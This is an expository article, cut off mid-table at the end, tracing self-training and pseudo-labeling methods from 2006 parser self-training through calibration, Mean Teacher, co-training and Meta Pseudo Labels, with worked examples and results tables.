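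If the reranker helps by supplying a different view of the sentence, as the second classifier does in co-training, then its most useful features should be the ones the first stage lacks. McClosky and colleagues tested this by building one reranker from features that the first stage already roughly captures and another from all the rest, and using each to label one million sentences. The system with the first reranker scored 90.4 and the system with the second scored 91.1, compared with 91.3 for the complete feature set. They took this as confirmation. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because they also used each limited reranker to pick the final trees for the test sentences, and part of the 0.7-point difference could come from that step rather than from self-training.

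Self-training helped most on sentences with no unfamiliar words, even though the news text expanded the parser's vocabulary from 39,548 words to 265,926. A better predictor of improvement was the number of new pairs of familiar words, either adjacent words or the head words of two linked constituents. After self-training, the parser tended to do worse on sentences with at most one new pair and better on sentences with two or more, up to somewhere between six and ten.

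Charniak's 1997 example suggests how self-training can help a parser. His training corpus contained no sentence with "profits" as the subject of "rose", so the pair's observed probability was zero. A parser can probably get a short sentence like "Profits rose sharply" right from the parts of speech alone. It can then use the count from that sentence to parse a long one where several nouns could be the subject. The parser's easy decisions thus provide evidence for its harder ones, and its labels contain information that was not in the treebank.

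To measure how much new word pairs matter, McClosky and colleagues replaced the original parser's five probability distributions, one at a time, with their self-trained versions. Replacing the one for head words raised the score from 89.8 to 90.1, and no other single replacement made a significant difference. Replacing all five raised the score to 90.8. New word pairs therefore account directly for about 30% of the gain, and the researchers concluded that they still lacked a complete explanation.

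### Gains without a reranker

The successful run on a tenth of the treebank agreed with Reichart and Rappoport's result from a year earlier. They used between 100 and 2,000 hand-parsed sentences, no reranker, and the same type of parser as Steedman and colleagues. Their parser labeled its whole pool of *Wall Street Journal* sentences once and retrained on all of the resulting trees, without filtering. Starting from 500 hand-parsed sentences, it scored 78.04 on section 23, compared with 74.3 for Steedman's self-training and 76.9 for co-training. It needed 700 hand-parsed sentences to reach 80, instead of 1,400.

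These results are surprising because the initial labels were poor. A parser trained on so little data scores between 40 and 80, so the retrained model learned from many wrong constituents. Reichart and Rappoport investigated why Steedman's version had failed. They repeated it, but selected trees by their real F-scores, calculated from the treebank's answers, instead of the parser's own estimates. Even so, choosing the best 20 of 30 trees in each round brought no improvement, and choosing the best 2,000 of 3,000 in a single step brought only a mediocre one. They concluded that the amount of self-labeled data was a major factor, and that Steedman's parser had had too little of it.

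A parser trained on a tiny treebank is limited mainly by coverage. It cannot parse some sentences at all, and many words are missing from its training data. In this setting, unfamiliar words predicted the benefit of self-training, which they had not done in the experiments with the full treebank. Even so, for sentences with about 50 unfamiliar words, the retrained parser did better than the original about 55% of the time and worse in most of the remaining cases.

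Small treebanks were one exception, and Huang and Harper (2009) reported another in *Self-Training PCFG Grammars with Latent Annotations Across Languages*, where self-training improved a single parser trained on the full treebank. Their parser divides each of the treebank's categories into subcategories that nobody has labeled. It might, for instance, separate noun phrases used as subjects from those used as objects. Each round of training splits every subcategory in two, then merges the pairs whose separation adds little.

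Huang and Harper had the parser label 210,000 news sentences in each language and gave the machine-made and hand-made trees equal total weight. The English score rose from 90.63 to 91.46. The Chinese score, where the treebank was smaller, rose from 84.15 to 85.18. The full two-stage system had gained about as much on English in 2006, using more than eight times as many unlabeled sentences.

More accurate labels can't explain why the parser with subcategories gained more from self-training than Charniak's parser did. The parser with subcategories scored 88.57 when trained on 40% of the English treebank. Charniak's parser, trained on all of it, scored 89.96 and so produced better labels. After each had trained on its own labels, the parser with subcategories scored 90.52 and Charniak's scored 90.18.

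The two parsers differed in how much additional data they could use. Charniak's parser has a fixed set of features, and beyond a certain point more text doesn't add any. The other parser can keep creating subcategories, but only while it has enough data to estimate their probabilities. When it was trained on 20% of the treebank, its accuracy peaked after five rounds of splitting and then fell because it had begun to overfit. With the self-labeled sentences added, accuracy was higher after five rounds and continued to rise through the sixth and seventh.

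Huang and Harper suggest that the self-labeled trees smooth the grammar's rule probabilities. A detailed grammar trained on the treebank alone gives many rules a probability of zero. Some of these rules are impossible, but others get zero only because the treebank is too small to include an example. The self-labeled trees come from a grammar with fewer subcategories, and they give some probability to the possible rules that the treebank missed. The self-labeled trees were useful only as a supplement, since a parser trained on them alone was no more accurate than one trained on the treebank alone.

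The reranker therefore explains the 2006 result well, but self-training does not always require one. Charniak's parser, already trained on 40,000 hand-parsed sentences, barely improved when retrained on its own choices, so it needed a second model that used other evidence to choose the parses. The small-treebank parsers and the parser with subcategories had more to gain from additional data, and they improved despite the labeling errors. Later designs that separate the labeling model from the learning model build on the 2006 case.

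However, errors had little opportunity to accumulate in any of the successful experiments. McClosky, Reichart, Huang and their colleagues each labeled the unlabeled text once and retrained once, whereas Steedman's parsers went through about 100 rounds. In 2008, McClosky and colleagues presumed that repeated rounds fail because the parser becomes increasingly biased, but noted that nobody had tested this with a large treebank.

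## Deep networks and misplaced confidence, 2013 onward

Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, trained a neural network that relabels its unlabeled data at every weight update, whereas the successful parsers had labeled their text only once. The method needs only a probability for each class, so it works with almost any classifier. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) called it "widely used in practice".

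### Lee's loss and the rising weight

In Lee's experiments each batch contained 32 human-labeled images and 256 unlabeled ones. The network predicts a class for every unlabeled image, and the most probable class becomes the pseudo-label, however low its probability. The network then trains on both groups at once, with the loss

L = (average loss on human labels) + α(t) × (average loss on pseudo-labels).

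The weight α(t), where t is the training epoch, is 0 for the first 100 epochs, rises linearly to 3 by epoch 600, and then stays there, so the pseudo-label average eventually counts three times as much as the human-label average.

The slow rise in the weight given to pseudo-labels matters because an untrained network with ten classes is right about one time in ten, so its first pseudo-labels are mostly wrong. Lee warned that too large a weight disturbs learning even from the human labels, while too small a weight wastes the unlabeled data. Lee also expected the gradual increase to keep training from settling early on a poor solution in which the pseudo-labels differ from the true labels.

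Lee tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using a network with one hidden layer. The table shows the percentage of test digits the network misclassified.

| Human labels | Trained on human labels only | With pseudo-labels | With pre-training and pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21.89 | 16.15 | 10.49 |
| 600 | 8.57 | 5.03 | 4.01 |
| 1,000 | 6.59 | 4.30 | 3.46 |
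| 3,000 | 3.72 | 2.80 | 2.69 |

For the last column, Lee first pre-trained the network to reconstruct partly erased images, which requires no labels. Lee gave no results for pre-training without pseudo-labels, so the column doesn't show how much the pseudo-labels add to pre-training.

With 100 human labels, the first network probably mislabeled about 13,000 of the nearly 60,000 unlabeled digits, assuming it had the same error rate on them as on the test digits. Training on the network's own labels still removed a quarter of the test errors. Digits suit the method well because images of the same digit look alike. A label that is wrong at one update can also change at the next.

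### Why a confident target lowers entropy

Lee explained the gains through entropy, which measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes. The formula is H = −Σ p ln p, summed over all classes. For two classes, entropy is 0.69 for an even split, 0.33 for a 90/10 split, and 0 when one class has all the probability.

In 2004, Grandvalet and Bengio's *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* had proposed training a classifier to fit the human labels while keeping its entropy low on the unlabeled data, with a factor λ setting the weight of the entropy term. They reasoned that unlabeled examples carry the most information when the classes overlap little, so a learner that wants to benefit from them should assume little overlap. Low entropy on the unlabeled examples pushes the boundary between classes into a gap in the data. They showed that self-training amounts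 to the case λ = 1, and suggested starting with a smaller λ and raising it slowly. Lee's α(t) has the same role as λ.

Training on a pseudo-label lowers the entropy of the network's prediction whether or not the label is correct. Suppose an image could be a dog or a cat, and the network gives "dog" a probability of p = 0.8, making it the pseudo-label. The derivative of the loss, p − y as before, is −0.2 for the dog score and 0.2 for the cat score. If a training step subtracts each derivative from its score, the dog score rises by 0.2 and the cat score falls by 0.2. This raises the probability of "dog" from 0.80 to 0.86 and lowers the entropy from 0.50 to 0.41.

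The same happens for any p below 1. The step widens the gap between the two scores in proportion to 1 − p, so p rises. Entropy then falls, because its slope with respect to p is ln((1 − p)/p), which is negative whenever p is above 0.5, as it always is for the predicted class. With more than two classes, a small enough step also lowers the entropy, provided that the target is the most probable class. None of this depends on the true class. In real training, all images share the same weights, so other images can pull the prediction back, but the image's own pseudo-label only pushes it toward certainty.

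Pseudo-labeling is only roughly equivalent to entropy minimization, though Lee called the two equivalent. Both losses reach zero when all the probability is on one class. But entropy is nearly flat around an even split, so minimizing it hardly moves a prediction near 50%, whereas the pseudo-label loss has its largest gradient there. With two classes, its gradient with respect to the gap between the class scores is about four times that of entropy when the predicted class has probability 0.6, and about half when it has probability 0.9. Lee's loss therefore has the most effect on the predictions that are most likely to be wrong, which is a good argument for the confidence threshold that later versions added. With a threshold, as *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* notes, training raises confidence only where it is already high.

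Lee measured the entropy of the predictions of a network trained on 600 labels. Pseudo-labels reduced it from 0.0349 to 0.0067 on the unlabeled digits and from 0.0317 to 0.0114 on the test digits. The drop in test error from 8.57% to 5.03% is evidence that the predictions improved, but the lower entropy alone is not, since wrong pseudo-labels would have lowered it too.

Grandvalet and Bengio also tested what happens when the assumption of little overlap fails. They generated points in two clusters but ran the true boundary between the classes through the middle of each cluster. A model that fits one bell-shaped distribution to each class got steadily worse as they added unlabeled points, much like the bird model described earlier. The entropy method performed about as well as training on the human labels alone, because Grandvalet and Bengio had chosen λ by testing on labeled examples, which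 drove it close to zero. A fixed weight, such as Lee's final value of 3, lacks this protection unless someone tunes it on labeled data, as Lee did.

### Fitting wrong labels

Deep networks can fit a wrong pseudo-label even when it contradicts the labels of similar examples, which a classifier limited to simple rules would struggle to do. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of an image dataset with random ones and found that standard networks could still fit the training set almost perfectly. Random labels have no pattern to learn, so the networks must have memorized them image by image.

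Networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorize exceptions, so stopping training early can keep them from learning wrong labels that are scattered at random. It offers little protection against a network's own labeling mistakes. In an experiment by Kamabattula and colleagues, a network learned such mistakes as early as it learned the correct labels.

### Calibration error and temperature scaling

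Self-training usually relies on confidence to keep wrong labels out, and this works only as well as confidence tracks accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured the mismatch with the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, sort the predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. For example, take 100 predictions that fall into three bins:

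| Average confidence in bin | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 0 points |
| 85% | 30 | 24 | 80% | 5 points |
| 96% | 50 | 42 | 84% | 12 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 12 = 7.5%. Self-training with a high threshold uses only predictions from the top bin, where the gap is 12 points, so the overall ECE can understate the miscalibration that affects it.

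Guo and colleagues found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4% to 10% for most of the networks and datasets they tried. On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for a five-layer network of a 1990s design, although the larger network was more accurate. Calibration was worse in deeper and wider networks and in those trained with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Guo and colleagues did not claim that these factors cause miscalibration, and their networks date from 2017 or earlier, so the numbers may not apply to newer designs.

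One proposed explanation for this overconfidence is that once a network classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly, it can still reduce the cross-entropy loss by becoming more confident. During one stretch of training on CIFAR-100, test error fell from 29% to 27% while test loss rose, meaning the network chose the right class more often but its probabilities got worse. Pseudo-labels add to this pressure because they apply the same all-or-nothing targets to thousands more images, some of them mislabeled.

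Temperature scaling is a simple fix that divides all of a network's raw scores by one number, T, before converting them to probabilities. With two classes and T = 2, a probability of 0.97 becomes 0.85. Engineers choose T by minimizing the loss on human-labeled examples that the network has not trained on. Temperature scaling cut the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%, and it matched or outperformed more complicated methods on most of the datasets.

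Dividing the logits by T never changes which class has the highest score, so it corrects no predictions. With two classes, it also leaves the ranking of predictions by confidence unchanged, so a threshold of 0.95 after scaling with T = 2 accepts the same examples as a threshold of about 0.997 before it. Scaling makes a confidence of 0.95 correspond more closely to 95% accuracy, and for an overconfident network this usually lets in fewer but more accurate labels. But it can't separate a right prediction from a wrong one that has the same raw confidence.

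### What overconfidence does to selection

In the earlier example with 250 human labels, the model accepted 6,000 pseudo-labels. Suppose its average confidence in them is 95%. If it is calibrated, 300 are wrong. If it is overconfident and only 85% are correct, 900 are wrong, more than three for every human label.

Recent measurements show that the gap can be much wider than that. Rahman, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *CalibrateMix*, examined FixMatch and FlexMatch, two widely used methods that accept pseudo-labels above a threshold (fixed in the first, adjusted for each class in the second). On CIFAR-100, predictions with a confidence above 90% were less than 65% accurate. Late in training, the methods were still using wrong pseudo-labels for more than 13% of the unlabeled images. (The first figure is a share of confident predictions and the second a share of all the unlabeled data, so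 they needn't match.)

Rahman and colleagues also compared these methods and a third, SoftMatch, with a network trained on the true labels of the whole training set. SoftMatch weights pseudo-labels instead of discarding those below a cutoff. The results below are for CIFAR-100 with 100 human labels per class.

| Method | Test error | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 22.9% | 15.7% |
| FlexMatch | 21.9% | 18.6% |
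| SoftMatch | 22.1% | 15.3% |
| True labels for all images | 19.4% | 6.8% |

The three methods came within four points of full supervision in accuracy, but their expected calibration error (ECE) was more than twice as high. With four labels per class, FixMatch's ECE was 35.9%. On the easier CIFAR-10 with 400 labels per class, it was 2.7%, compared with 2.2% for full supervision. The comparison doesn't include a network trained on the few human labels alone, so the overconfidence caused by pseudo-labels can't be separated from the overconfidence caused by having few labels.

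### Selecting by uncertainty

Another approach is to select predictions whose confidence is more trustworthy, without recalibrating the whole network. Rizve, Duarte and colleagues (2021), in *In Defense of Pseudo-Labeling*, did this by checking how stable each prediction is. Their network uses dropout, which switches off random units during training, in this case 30% of them. They kept dropout on during labeling, ran each image through the network ten times, and used the standard deviation of the ten probabilities as the prediction's uncertainty.

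Two images can have the same average probability of 0.90 for "dog" over ten predictions, even if the predictions range from 0.87 to 0.93 for one image and from 0.60 to 0.99 for the other. A confidence threshold gives the same result for both. Rizve and colleagues accepted a label only if its average probability was at least 0.7 and its standard deviation was at most 0.05, so they would accept "dog" for the first image but not the second. An image without an accepted label could still provide a negative label, such as "not a ship", if the network gave that class a probability of at most 0.05 with almost no variation.

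Tightening the limit on uncertainty lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of the accepted predictions. An experiment on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 human labels compared three selection rules: accepting every prediction, accepting only confident ones, and accepting only those that were both confident and within the uncertainty limit. The third rule accepted fewer images at first, but its pseudo-labels were the most accurate, and they remained so in the last rounds, when it had accepted most of the unlabeled set.

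The full method reached a test error of 8.2% on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 labels, compared with 21% and 22% for two earlier pseudo-labeling methods. With 4,000 labels it reached 6.4%, slightly better than the 6.8% of MixMatch, a strong competitor of a different type. Parts of the method other than the uncertainty rule also contributed to these results. Rizve and colleagues started each round from a fresh network and relabeled all the data, which limits how long labeling errors persist. They also applied temperature scaling with T = 2 and balanced the accepted labels across classes. The comparison of selection rules is therefore better evidence for the uncertainty rule than these error rates are.

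The ten runs all use the weights of one network, so a mistake that comes from something the network learned thoroughly, such as an association between snow and dogs, is likely to appear in all ten. The uncertainty will then be low even though the label is wrong.

### Calibrating while the network trains

Applying temperature scaling after self-training doesn't correct the wrong labels the network has already trained on. Applying it only once, at the start, doesn't keep the network calibrated. If a calibrated network accepts labels at 95% confidence and then fits them all with nearly 100% confidence, it is still only 95% accurate on those images, so it is overconfident by about five points. *Are We Overconfident in Models and Results* (2026), a paper on three-dimensional medical scans, calls this "calibration collapse" and notes that confidence alone can't detect it.

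*CaliMatch* (Bae, Kim and Do, 2025) calibrates the network throughout training. After every epoch, it sorts predictions on a human-labeled validation set into confidence bins, measures the accuracy in each, and adjusts the targets for the labeled training images to match. If predictions at 95% confidence are right 80% of the time, a labeled cat image that the network recognizes with 95% confidence gets a target of 0.80 for "cat" instead of 1, with the remaining 0.20 spread over the other classes. The network also learns a temperature that scales its probabilities, and *CaliMatch* uses the scaled probabilities to select pseudo-labels.

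The tests used data where some unlabeled images belonged to none of the labeled classes, which makes confident errors especially likely. The method also calibrates the detector for such images. The table compares versions of the method on CIFAR-100, with 60% of the unlabeled images from unknown classes.

| Version | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 25.6% | 65.65% |
| Only the detector calibrated | 22.3% | 66.16% |
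| Only the classifier calibrated | 3.3% | 66.96% |
| Both calibrated | 2.5% | 68.56% |

Calibrating the classifier removed most of the calibration error but added only 1.3 points of accuracy, about as much as the variation between runs of the uncalibrated version. On the harder TinyImageNet, the full method cut the ECE from 41.3% to 23.3% and raised accuracy by 0.6 points. Rahman and colleagues reduced overconfidence with a form of mixup (training on blends of two images and their labels). On the large WebVision dataset, their method lowered FixMatch's ECE from 12.5% to 10.4%, but the test error stayed at 44.5%. Better calibration seems to help accuracy somewhat, but much less than one might expect from the drop in calibration error.

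### Confident errors in a calibrated model

A model can be well calibrated and still make many errors. Of the predictions it makes with 95% confidence, one in twenty is wrong, and its confidence scores don't show which. One version of Rahman and colleagues' method, which skipped an initial training phase, had a lower expected calibration error than SoftMatch on CIFAR-100 with four labels per class (16.5% versus 26.4%), but it misclassified 87% of the test images, compared with 37% for SoftMatch.

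A confidence score also omits how the remaining probability is distributed. A prediction of 90% "dog" may put the other 10% entirely on "cat" or spread it over every other class. *CoVar* (2026) argues that calibration methods still judge reliability mainly by confidence or total entropy, and proposes measuring how concentrated the remaining probability is as a separate signal. An image with one strong rival class probably lies near the boundary between the two classes, so there is more reason to doubt its label.

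Calibration is also an average over many predictions, so it can hide the most damaging errors. In the earlier example of drift, 200 of the 300 wrong labels were cats among the 700 images labeled "dog". A model can be calibrated at 95% over all 6,000 labels and still be only 71% accurate on those 700, because it is 98% accurate on the rest. Its ECE over all classes would be close to zero. Measuring calibration separately for each class would reveal the problem, but that requires enough spare human labels in every class, and people use self-training because they have few labels.

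## Separating the labeling model from the learning model, 2017 onward

Researchers can use a separate component to produce the labels, as they did with the reranker for parsing in 2006, instead of calibrating the network that learns. Deep-learning versions of this approach differ in how much the labeling and learning components have in common.

### Mean Teacher

Tarvainen and Valpola started from the Π model, a form of consistency regularization. One network processes each image twice, with different random alterations, and the loss penalizes any difference between the two predictions. Each prediction is the target for the other, so the same network produces the targets and learns from them.

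Their alternative, Mean Teacher, uses a running average of the student's past weights as the teacher:

θ′ₜ = α θ′ₜ₋₁ + (1 − α) θₜ

Here θₜ stands for the student's weights after training step t, θ′ₜ for the teacher's, and α is a number slightly below 1, called the decay. Each training step works as follows:

1. The student and the teacher process the same images with different random alterations.
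2. The student takes a gradient step that lowers its cross-entropy loss on the human labels, plus a weighted penalty for the squared difference between its predictions and the teacher's.
3. The formula moves the teacher's weights slightly toward the student's new ones. The teacher gets no gradient of its own.

The decay α determines how long the teacher retains old weights. After n steps, the contribution of a past student's weights has been multiplied by αⁿ, so it halves about every 69 steps at a decay of 0.99 and every 693 steps at 0.999. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, Tarvainen and Valpola used 0.99 for the first 40,000 steps, while the student was improving quickly and its old weights were soon out of date, and 0.999 after that.

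Averaging the student's weights filters out brief errors. Suppose a few batches shift the student's weights so that it labels a cat "dog", and the shift lasts 20 steps. At a decay of 0.999, the teacher moves only 2% of the way toward the shifted weights. If the shift lasts 2,300 steps, the teacher moves 90% of the way. The SVHN runs lasted 180,000 steps, so averaging only delays persistent errors.

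The table shows the percentage of SVHN test images that each method misclassified.

| Human labels | Human labels only | Π model | Mean Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 27.77 | 9.69 | 4.35 |
| 500 | 16.88 | 6.83 | 4.18 |
| 1,000 | 12.32 | 4.95 | 3.95 |
| 73,257 (all) | 2.75 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

Mean Teacher helped most when labels were scarce. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, its error was 12.3%, compared with 13.2% for the Π model and 12.2% for an older method that averages past predictions instead of weights.

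Mean Teacher's most striking result was on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. With labels for a tenth of the images, the share of images whose true class was missing from the network's top five guesses fell from a previous best of 35.2% to 9.1%. Most of that drop probably came from using a much larger, 152-layer network. Qiao, Shen and colleagues ran Mean Teacher's published code with an 18-layer network for *Deep Co-Training for Semi-Supervised Image Recognition* (2018) and got an error of 23.6%, compared with 27.5% for the same network trained on the labeled tenth alone.

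Tarvainen and Valpola also removed parts of the method. Without the feedback from the averaged teacher, the student learned more slowly and began to overfit earlier. The method performed poorly with neither image alterations nor dropout, so averaging the weights did not by itself make the teacher different enough from the student.

### The averaged teacher converges to its student

Ke, Wang and colleagues (2019) argued in *Dual Student* that an averaged teacher eventually provides no information the student lacks. If the student's weights move a distance d in the same direction at every step, a teacher with decay α trails them by αd/(1 − α), which is 99d when α is 0.99. As the steps get smaller toward the end of training, so does the gap. Ke and colleagues proved more generally that if the student's weights converge, their running average converges to the same point.

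Ke and colleagues trained two pairs of networks on CIFAR-10, one made up of a student and its averaged teacher and the other of two independent networks. The student's and teacher's weights and predictions grew closer during training until the distance between them was almost zero, while the independent networks stayed farther apart. In a separate two-class experiment, Ke and colleagues followed an image that the student had misclassified. The averaged teacher kept giving it the same wrong target, and the student never corrected the error. A network that exchanged labels with an independent partner corrected the same error quickly.

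Replacing the averaged teacher with a second network gives better evidence of harm than one image or the convergence of teacher and student. Convergence alone doesn't prove harm because the teacher becomes a copy only when the student has almost stopped changing, and Tarvainen and Valpola had found that the teacher was more accurate than the student for most of training. With a second network, the error on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 labels fell from 18.8% to 15.7%, although the 18.8% comes from another group's training setup. Ke and colleagues also trained a network on labeled digits from one handwriting dataset and unlabeled digits from another. Accuracy on the second dataset was 69.1% without the unlabeled digits, 80.4% with Mean Teacher and 91.5% with two networks. Mean Teacher's accuracy also declined when training continued for too long.

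### Two networks that label for each other

The original co-training method needed two different views of each example, which an ordinary photograph doesn't provide. Deep versions instead give the whole image to two networks and rely on their different random starting weights to make their mistakes differ.

Qiao and colleagues found that this difference can disappear. Their method, Deep Co-Training, penalizes disagreement on unlabeled images with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the two networks' average prediction minus the average of their entropies. If one network gives "dog" 90% and "cat" 10%, and the other gives the reverse, the penalty is 0.693 − 0.325 ≈ 0.37. If both make the same prediction, the penalty is zero, even if that prediction is wrong.

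When Qiao and colleagues trained with this penalty and the human labels alone, validation accuracy on SVHN suddenly dropped around epoch 400, while the training losses still looked normal. The researchers suspected that the two networks had become near-copies. They tested this with adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly to fool a particular network. At the same point in training, examples made to fool one network also began to fool the other.

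The full method adds a loss term that keeps the networks different. It makes adversarial examples for each network and trains the other to classify them the same way as the originals. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, the error was 9.0%, compared with 12.3% for Mean Teacher. On ImageNet with a tenth of the labels and the same 18-layer network, the top-1 error was 46.5%, compared with 49.1% for Mean Teacher and 52.2% for training on the labeled images alone.

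*Dual Student* keeps the networks apart more simply by restricting which labels they exchange. An image counts as stable for a network if a slight alteration doesn't change the predicted class and the network's confidence is above a threshold on at least one of the two versions. If the image is stable for only one network, that network labels it for the other. If it is stable for both, the network whose two predictions are more alike supplies the label. If it is stable for neither, they exchange no label for it.

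Ke and colleagues compared this with a version that always penalized disagreement. The table shows error rates on CIFAR-10.

| Human labels | Exchange on all images | Exchange on stable images only |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17.4% | 15.7% |
| 2,000 | 13.8% | 11.5% |
| 4,000 | 10.2% | 9.7% |

Exchanging labels on all images lowered accuracy late in training. With 1,000 labels, the confidence threshold accounted for less than half of the improvement, since the error was 16.5% when the threshold was set to zero and the stability test was kept.

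Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation with Cross Pseudo Supervision*, applied the idea to segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel. Two networks each convert their predictions to hard pseudo-labels, and each trains on the other's. The metric was mean intersection over union, which is the overlap between the predicted and true regions of a class divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. On a dataset of street scenes with labels for one image in 16, about 186 images, the method scored 4.9 points higher than training on the labeled images alone. With labels for half the images, the gain was 2.4 points.

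A single network trained on its own label maps performed poorly, which Chen and colleagues attribute mainly to the network fitting its own mistakes. Two networks also did better than one when both versions used CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another, so altering the images did not fully replace the second network.

In *CLS* (Yao, Shen and colleagues, 2022), each of two networks trains on its own labels and on the other's confident ones. A pseudo-label's weight is one minus the ratio of its entropy to the largest possible entropy. With two classes, a 99/1 prediction gets a weight of about 0.92 and a 55/45 prediction gets less than 0.01. The networks exchange only labels whose weight exceeds a threshold, because exchanging everything risks making the two networks alike. Each network also provides a complementary label, the class it predicts as least likely, which is much less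 likely to be wrong than a pseudo-label but contains less information.

The gains shrink quickly as more networks train together. The table shows the average error of a single network on CIFAR-10 after training in groups of different sizes.

| Networks trained together | Deep Co-Training, 4,000 labels | *Dual Student*, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.03% | 15.74% |
| 4 | 8.54% | 14.97% |
| 8 | 8.35% | 14.77% |

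Using a stronger second network helped more than adding networks. When Ke and colleagues replaced one of the two networks with a stronger design of about the same size, the other network's error fell from 15.7% to 13.4%. With a design more than three times as large, it fell to 12.4%. The stronger network was both more accurate and built differently, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. *n-CPS* (Filipiak, Tempczyk and Cygan, 2021) extended cross pseudo supervision to more than two networks and improved on the original, but it also combined the networks' predictions by voting at test time, which usually helps regardless of how the networks were trained.

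### A teacher that learns from its student's results

All of these methods judge a pseudo-label by the networks' own predictions. Pham, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Meta Pseudo Labels*, instead judge it by its effect on the student's performance on human-labeled images. Each step has four parts:

1. The teacher predicts class probabilities for a batch of unlabeled images and samples a hard pseudo-label for each one.
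2. The student takes one gradient step on those pseudo-labels.
3. The student's loss on a batch of human-labeled images shows whether that step helped.
4. If it helped, the teacher's update makes the sampled pseudo-labels more probable. If it did harm, the update makes them less probable.

The third part needs only two gradients, the gradient g of the student's loss on the pseudo-labels and the gradient k of its loss on the human labels. With step size η, a step on the pseudo-labels changes the human-label loss by about −η(g · k), so that loss falls when the gradients point in similar directions and g · k is positive. In their experiments, Pham and colleagues divided g · k by the lengths of both gradients because its raw values ranged from about −50,000 to 50,000 and made training unstable.

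This gives the human labels some influence over the pseudo-labels of other images. If the teacher labels an unlabeled image of a cat "dog", the student's step makes the student more likely to classify similar images as dogs, which raises its loss on any labeled cats in the batch that resemble this one. The teacher then becomes less likely to label the image "dog". But if no labeled cat looks like this one, g · k will be close to zero, or its sign will depend on unrelated images, so the mistake may persist.

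Pham and colleagues illustrated the method on 2,000 points forming two interlocking crescents, with three labeled points in each. A classifier trained on the six labels drew a poor boundary. Ordinary pseudo-labeling copied its errors and, in a typical run, misclassified half the points. The teacher with feedback found the right boundary much more often.

Meta Pseudo Labels, which updates the teacher using feedback from the student, reached 73.9% accuracy on ImageNet with a tenth of the labels. Unsupervised Data Augmentation, the consistency regularization method also used to train its teacher, reached 68.1%. When trained on all of ImageNet plus 130 million unlabeled images, Meta Pseudo Labels reached 90.2%. Noisy Student, an earlier self-training method, reached 88.4% with the same network design and unlabeled images. Noisy Student trains a student on labels from a fixed teacher, then makes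 that student the teacher for the next round. The larger Meta Pseudo Labels run took 11 days on 2,048 cores of Google's specialized chips.

The feedback itself adds a modest amount, and more when the teacher is better. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels.

| How the teacher was trained | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels | 83.8% | 84.1% |
| Mixup | 84.2% | 84.8% |
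| Random image alterations | 85.5% | 87.6% |

When Pham and colleagues used the same 4,000 images as both the labeled and "unlabeled" sets, feedback still raised accuracy from 82.1% to 83.7%, so part of its benefit does not come from correcting labels on unlabeled images. They see this as a form of regularization, in which the teacher's changing labels keep the student from overfitting.

It is also unclear how much the method needs a second network. *Self Meta Pseudo Labels* (2022) describes a version that drops the separate teacher to save memory. One network labels the images and trains on its own labels, and a second update then adjusts it according to how well the first update worked on human-labeled examples.

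### Debiased Self-Training

Most image classifiers consist of a large backbone, which turns an image into a list of features, and a small head, which turns the features into class probabilities. *Debiased Self-Training for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) separates only the heads. The main head produces the pseudo-labels but is trained only on human labels. A second head, the pseudo head, is trained only on the pseudo-labels. Training either head also updates the shared backbone, and the pseudo head is not needed after training.

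In cross labeling, a mistake can pass from the first network to the second and back. With a separate pseudo head, the pseudo-labels never train the main head directly, but they can still affect it through the shared backbone, whose features change as the pseudo head learns.

The method also trains a third, worst-case head to classify the human-labeled images correctly while contradicting as many of the current pseudo-labels as possible. It then trains the backbone to change its features until even this head gives the unlabeled images their pseudo-labels. If a boundary can fit every human label and still cut through a dense group of images, the worst-case head tends to find it, and training the backbone then moves the group away from that boundary.

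Training with a worst-case head assumes that the pseudo-labels are mostly right. It scores that head against the main head's labels because the true labels are unknown. If the main head gives a whole group the wrong class, this training presumably pulls the group more firmly into that class.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues tested each part on CIFAR-100 with four labels per class. They used a 50-layer network pretrained on ImageNet, either with labels or with a self-supervised method that needs none. The table shows test accuracy.

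| Version | Pretrained with labels | Pretrained without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 48.2% | 46.5% |
| FixMatch (one head) | 53.1% | 51.4% |
| Two heads that label for each other | 53.4% | 52.5% |
| Separate main and pseudo heads | 60.6% | 60.9% |
| Separate heads and worst-case head | 70.4% | 68.2% |

Letting two heads label for each other brought almost no gain over FixMatch, while not training the labeling head on pseudo-labels raised accuracy by seven to ten points. Both versions have two heads on one backbone, so this is the clearest evidence that the benefit comes from protecting the labeling head. The separate pseudo head had an extra layer; with a simpler head, accuracy was 58.2% and 59.0%. Adding the worst-case head raised accuracy by about as much again. During training, the accuracy of FixMatch's pseudo-labels fell below 60%, while the full method's stayed above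 70%.

### Pretrained backbones and repeated rounds

A pretrained backbone already has useful features, so separating the labeling model from the learning model might be unnecessary. Chen, Jiang and colleagues compared the methods on 11 image datasets, from pet breeds to aircraft models, again with four labels per class. The table shows average accuracy.

| Method | Pretrained with labels | Pretrained without labels |
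|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 53.2% | 51.2% |
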